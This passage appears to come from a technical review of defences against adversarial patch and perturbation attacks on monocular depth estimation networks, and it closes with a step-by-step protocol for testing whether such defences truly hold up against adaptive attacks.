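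The 2023 study reports almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. These are the best results for any defence against patches on depth models, but it is unclear from the headline figures whether the attacker optimised new patches against the hardened network, and therefore how well the network would withstand an adaptive attack.

### Filtering patches and detecting queries

Many patch defences for classifiers don't transfer to depth estimation. PatchCleanser, for example, moves a mask across the image and checks whether the predicted class changes, but depth models don't predict a class. Cheng and colleagues also rule out defences that predict from a small part of the image, because they say depth models need the whole scene. That argument is less certain, since some convolutional depth networks have done almost as well from a sparse set of carefully chosen pixels as from the full image.

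Local gradient smoothing can be applied to models that don't output classes. The "gradient" is the difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels. The defence smooths areas with a lot of fine detail, which adversarial patches usually have. Cheng and colleagues applied it to clean images and found that it altered 25.2% of the image area and caused a relative error of 23.3%, averaged over four depth networks and three optical-flow networks. For the depth networks alone, it altered about 30% of the area and caused about 17% error. A defence that shifts ordinary predictions by 17% does more harm than many attacks, so they rejected it without reporting how well it stops *BadPart* or any other attack, including adaptive ones.

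Blacklight is designed to detect query attacks, which often submit many similar images. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of each image a service receives and flags the image if its hash matches an earlier one. After 800,000 queries to Monodepth2, *BadPart* had caused an error of 88.9 metres, and Blacklight had flagged none of the queries. The test was adaptive, meaning that Cheng and colleagues had prepared the attack with Blacklight in mind.

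Blacklight doesn't alter the image or the network, so it can't reduce clean accuracy. Its drawback would be false alarms, which Cheng and colleagues don't report. These could be a problem for a service that processes video, because consecutive frames look alike. A detector like this also does nothing against a perturbation that the attacker computed on another model.

### Averaging over shifted copies

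*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, October 2025) proposes a defence that needs no retraining. The defence shifts the image by up to $d$ pixels in each direction, computes the network's internal features for every shifted copy, realigns the features and averages them. With $d=3$ there are $N=49$ copies.

If the perturbation affected each copy in an unrelated way, averaging would shrink its effect by a factor of $\sqrt{49}=7$. The effects are in fact correlated. If they have equal size and an average correlation of $\rho$, the share that remains is

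$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41 in the layers of an image classifier. By this formula, correlations in that range would leave between a third and two thirds of the effect, instead of a seventh.

The benefit for depth was modest. On NYU Depth v2 with the DINOv2 ViT-B backbone, the defence reduced the attacked RMSE from 0.645 to 0.564 metres, removing about a third of the error the attack added to the clean RMSE of 0.396. With the larger ViT-L backbone, it removed only 7%. The headline figure of 68.3% for depth is based on squared relative error, which gives much more weight to the largest errors.

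Lao and colleagues don't describe the depth attack as adaptive, and they don't report the clean depth error with the defence on. They did run adaptive attacks on an adversarially trained small-image classifier. Under 100 steps of PGD, averaging raised its accuracy from 46.4% to 55.2%, and an adaptive attack lowered that to 52.4%. About two thirds of the gain survived, so at least some of the protection is real for classification. Averaging also raised clean accuracy very slightly on two classification datasets.

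They also argue that the defence makes adaptive attacks impractical, because computing gradients through all 49 copies of one image takes 10.6 gigabytes of memory. That is a lot of memory, but requiring it does not make the defence robust. The graphics card that Cheng and colleagues used for *BadPart* has 48 gigabytes, and an attacker could save memory by computing the gradient one copy at a time. A query-only attack needs only the forward passes, which take about 0.65 gigabytes.

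### Dithering

Belousov and colleagues proposed a simpler defence in May 2026, based on Floyd–Steinberg dithering. The dithering rounds each colour channel to one of $K$ levels, pixel by pixel, and spreads each rounding error over neighbouring pixels not yet processed. With $K=3$, every value becomes 0, half brightness or full brightness. A blur can then smooth the resulting speckle.

The tests used a depth model with the ViT-S backbone and an attack budget of 3/255. The adaptive attacker rounded the image during some or all steps and used a straight-through estimator. Ten settings were tried, and the most damaging result was kept. The table gives the RMSE in metres on NYU Depth v2, and SIA stands for the Structure Invariant Attack.

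| Defence | Clean | PGD | Adaptive PGD | SIA | Adaptive SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | – | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.91 or 0.94 |
| Dithering, $K=3$ | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, $K=3$, and blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Dithering, $K=5$ | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 1.96 |
| Dithering, $K=15$ | 0.51 | 1.79 | 2.27 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

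The paper gives two values for the adaptive attack on blurred images. At face value, dithering with $K=3$ is very effective, adding 0.04 metres to the clean error and keeping the attacked error below 1 metre. Dithering and blur together add 0.13 metres to the clean error.

Two findings cast doubt on the adaptive results. First, knowing the defence should never weaken an attack, since the attacker can always fall back on the oblivious version. Yet the adaptive SIA did no better than the oblivious one against dithering with blur, and clearly worse at $K=15$, where the defence hardly worked. Second, when the attacker rounded the image at every step, the attack failed even against an undefended classifier, which kept 91.6% accuracy instead of falling to 0.4%. Five of the ten settings used this rounding, so they add little to the test.

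The adaptive attack, as described, imitates the rounding but not the blur, even though the blur is easier to differentiate. A better attack would include both and might also favour smooth perturbations. Dithering roughly preserves the average brightness of each small area, so a change that brightens a whole area should survive better than one that varies from pixel to pixel.

Belousov and colleagues ran only gradient-based attacks because they considered white-box access strictly stronger than black-box access. A white-box attacker does know more, but a particular white-box attack can still do worse than a query-only one if its gradients are poor. A query-only test is especially worth running against a defence built on rounding, since rounding can make gradients uninformative.

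### Lens scratches and a retrained model

He et al. tested defences against their lens scratches on the depth model md4all. They fine-tuned it for 10 epochs on driving images, adding random scratches to half of them, then ran their CMA-ES search again on the fine-tuned model. The attack was therefore adaptive, and because CMA-ES needs no gradients, gradient masking couldn't have protected the model. The table gives relative errors and shifts in per cent.

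| Scene | Model | Clean error | Shift closer | Shift farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Original | 6.6 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| Day | Fine-tuned | 4.5 | −13.5 | +11.4 |
| Night | Original | 13.9 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| Night | Fine-tuned | 19.8 | −33.5 | +20.2 |

Fine-tuning barely reduced the attack's effect and considerably increased the error on clean night images. One likely reason is that the training scratches were random. Random scratches had shifted the original model's night predictions by only 3.3% on average, so few training examples were as harmful as an optimised scratch. Training on optimised scratches might work better, but each one would require a new search.

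Software that removes lens flare also had limited success. Two such programs reduced the "farther" shift at night from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, leaving 30% to 45% of the shift. The program that did better at night also erased real headlights, and the two raised the processing time per frame from 15 milliseconds to about 50 and 170. The general image-enhancement method that weakened the "farther" attack most, to 15.9%, also shifted clean predictions by 7.8%. Another increased the "closer" shift from 32.4% to 37.8%. He and colleagues don't mention re-optimising the scratches for any of these filters, so an adaptive attack might do more damage.

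### An order for the tests

Cheap tests should come first, because they show whether the results of the expensive ones will mean anything.

1. Compare predictions on clean images with the defence on and off. If the defence shifts them about as much as the attack would, as local gradient smoothing can, there is little reason to continue.

2. Run the white-box attack with the defence off, from several random starts, and add steps until the error stops rising. A small error here is a warning about the attack, because too few steps can make even an undefended model look robust.

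3. Switch the defence on and compute gradients through every part of it. One warning sign is a single large step that does more damage than many small ones. Another is an error that stays low as the budget grows. With an unlimited budget the attacker can replace the whole picture, so a low error at that point means the search has failed.

4. Check the gradient $g$ against the model's actual response. For a few random patterns $u$, the slope $u\cdot g$ should be close to
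$$\frac{J(x+\sigma u)-J(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma},$$
where $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to increase. Each check takes two queries. The step $\sigma$ has to be large enough to cross the defence's rounding levels, so the tester should run the same check on the undefended model to see how much disagreement is normal. Much more disagreement with the defence on points to masking.

5. Build an adaptive attack that replaces or averages the parts of the defence that spoil gradients, and try it on the undefended model first. If it fails there, or does less damage to the defended model than an oblivious attack, it needs more work.

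6. Transfer perturbations from the undefended version of the model and from at least one other network, using momentum and the Structure Invariant Attack. If they do more damage than the direct attacks in steps 3 and 5, those attacks missed something.

7. Run *BadPart* and a random search through the complete defended system, using a small patch so that the output ceiling doesn't hide the differences. Then run the white-box attack with the same patch. A larger error from either query-only attack is the clearest sign of masking. Attacking single images first saves queries, but the test still needs a generous limit, because *BadPart* can take tens of thousands of queries to have much effect even without a defence. If the defence is random, the tester should also repeat some queries to find out how much the depth map varies by itself.

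The error reported for each image should be the largest that any of these attacks caused. Averaging the errors separately for each attack can make the model look safer than it is, because different attacks may succeed on different images.
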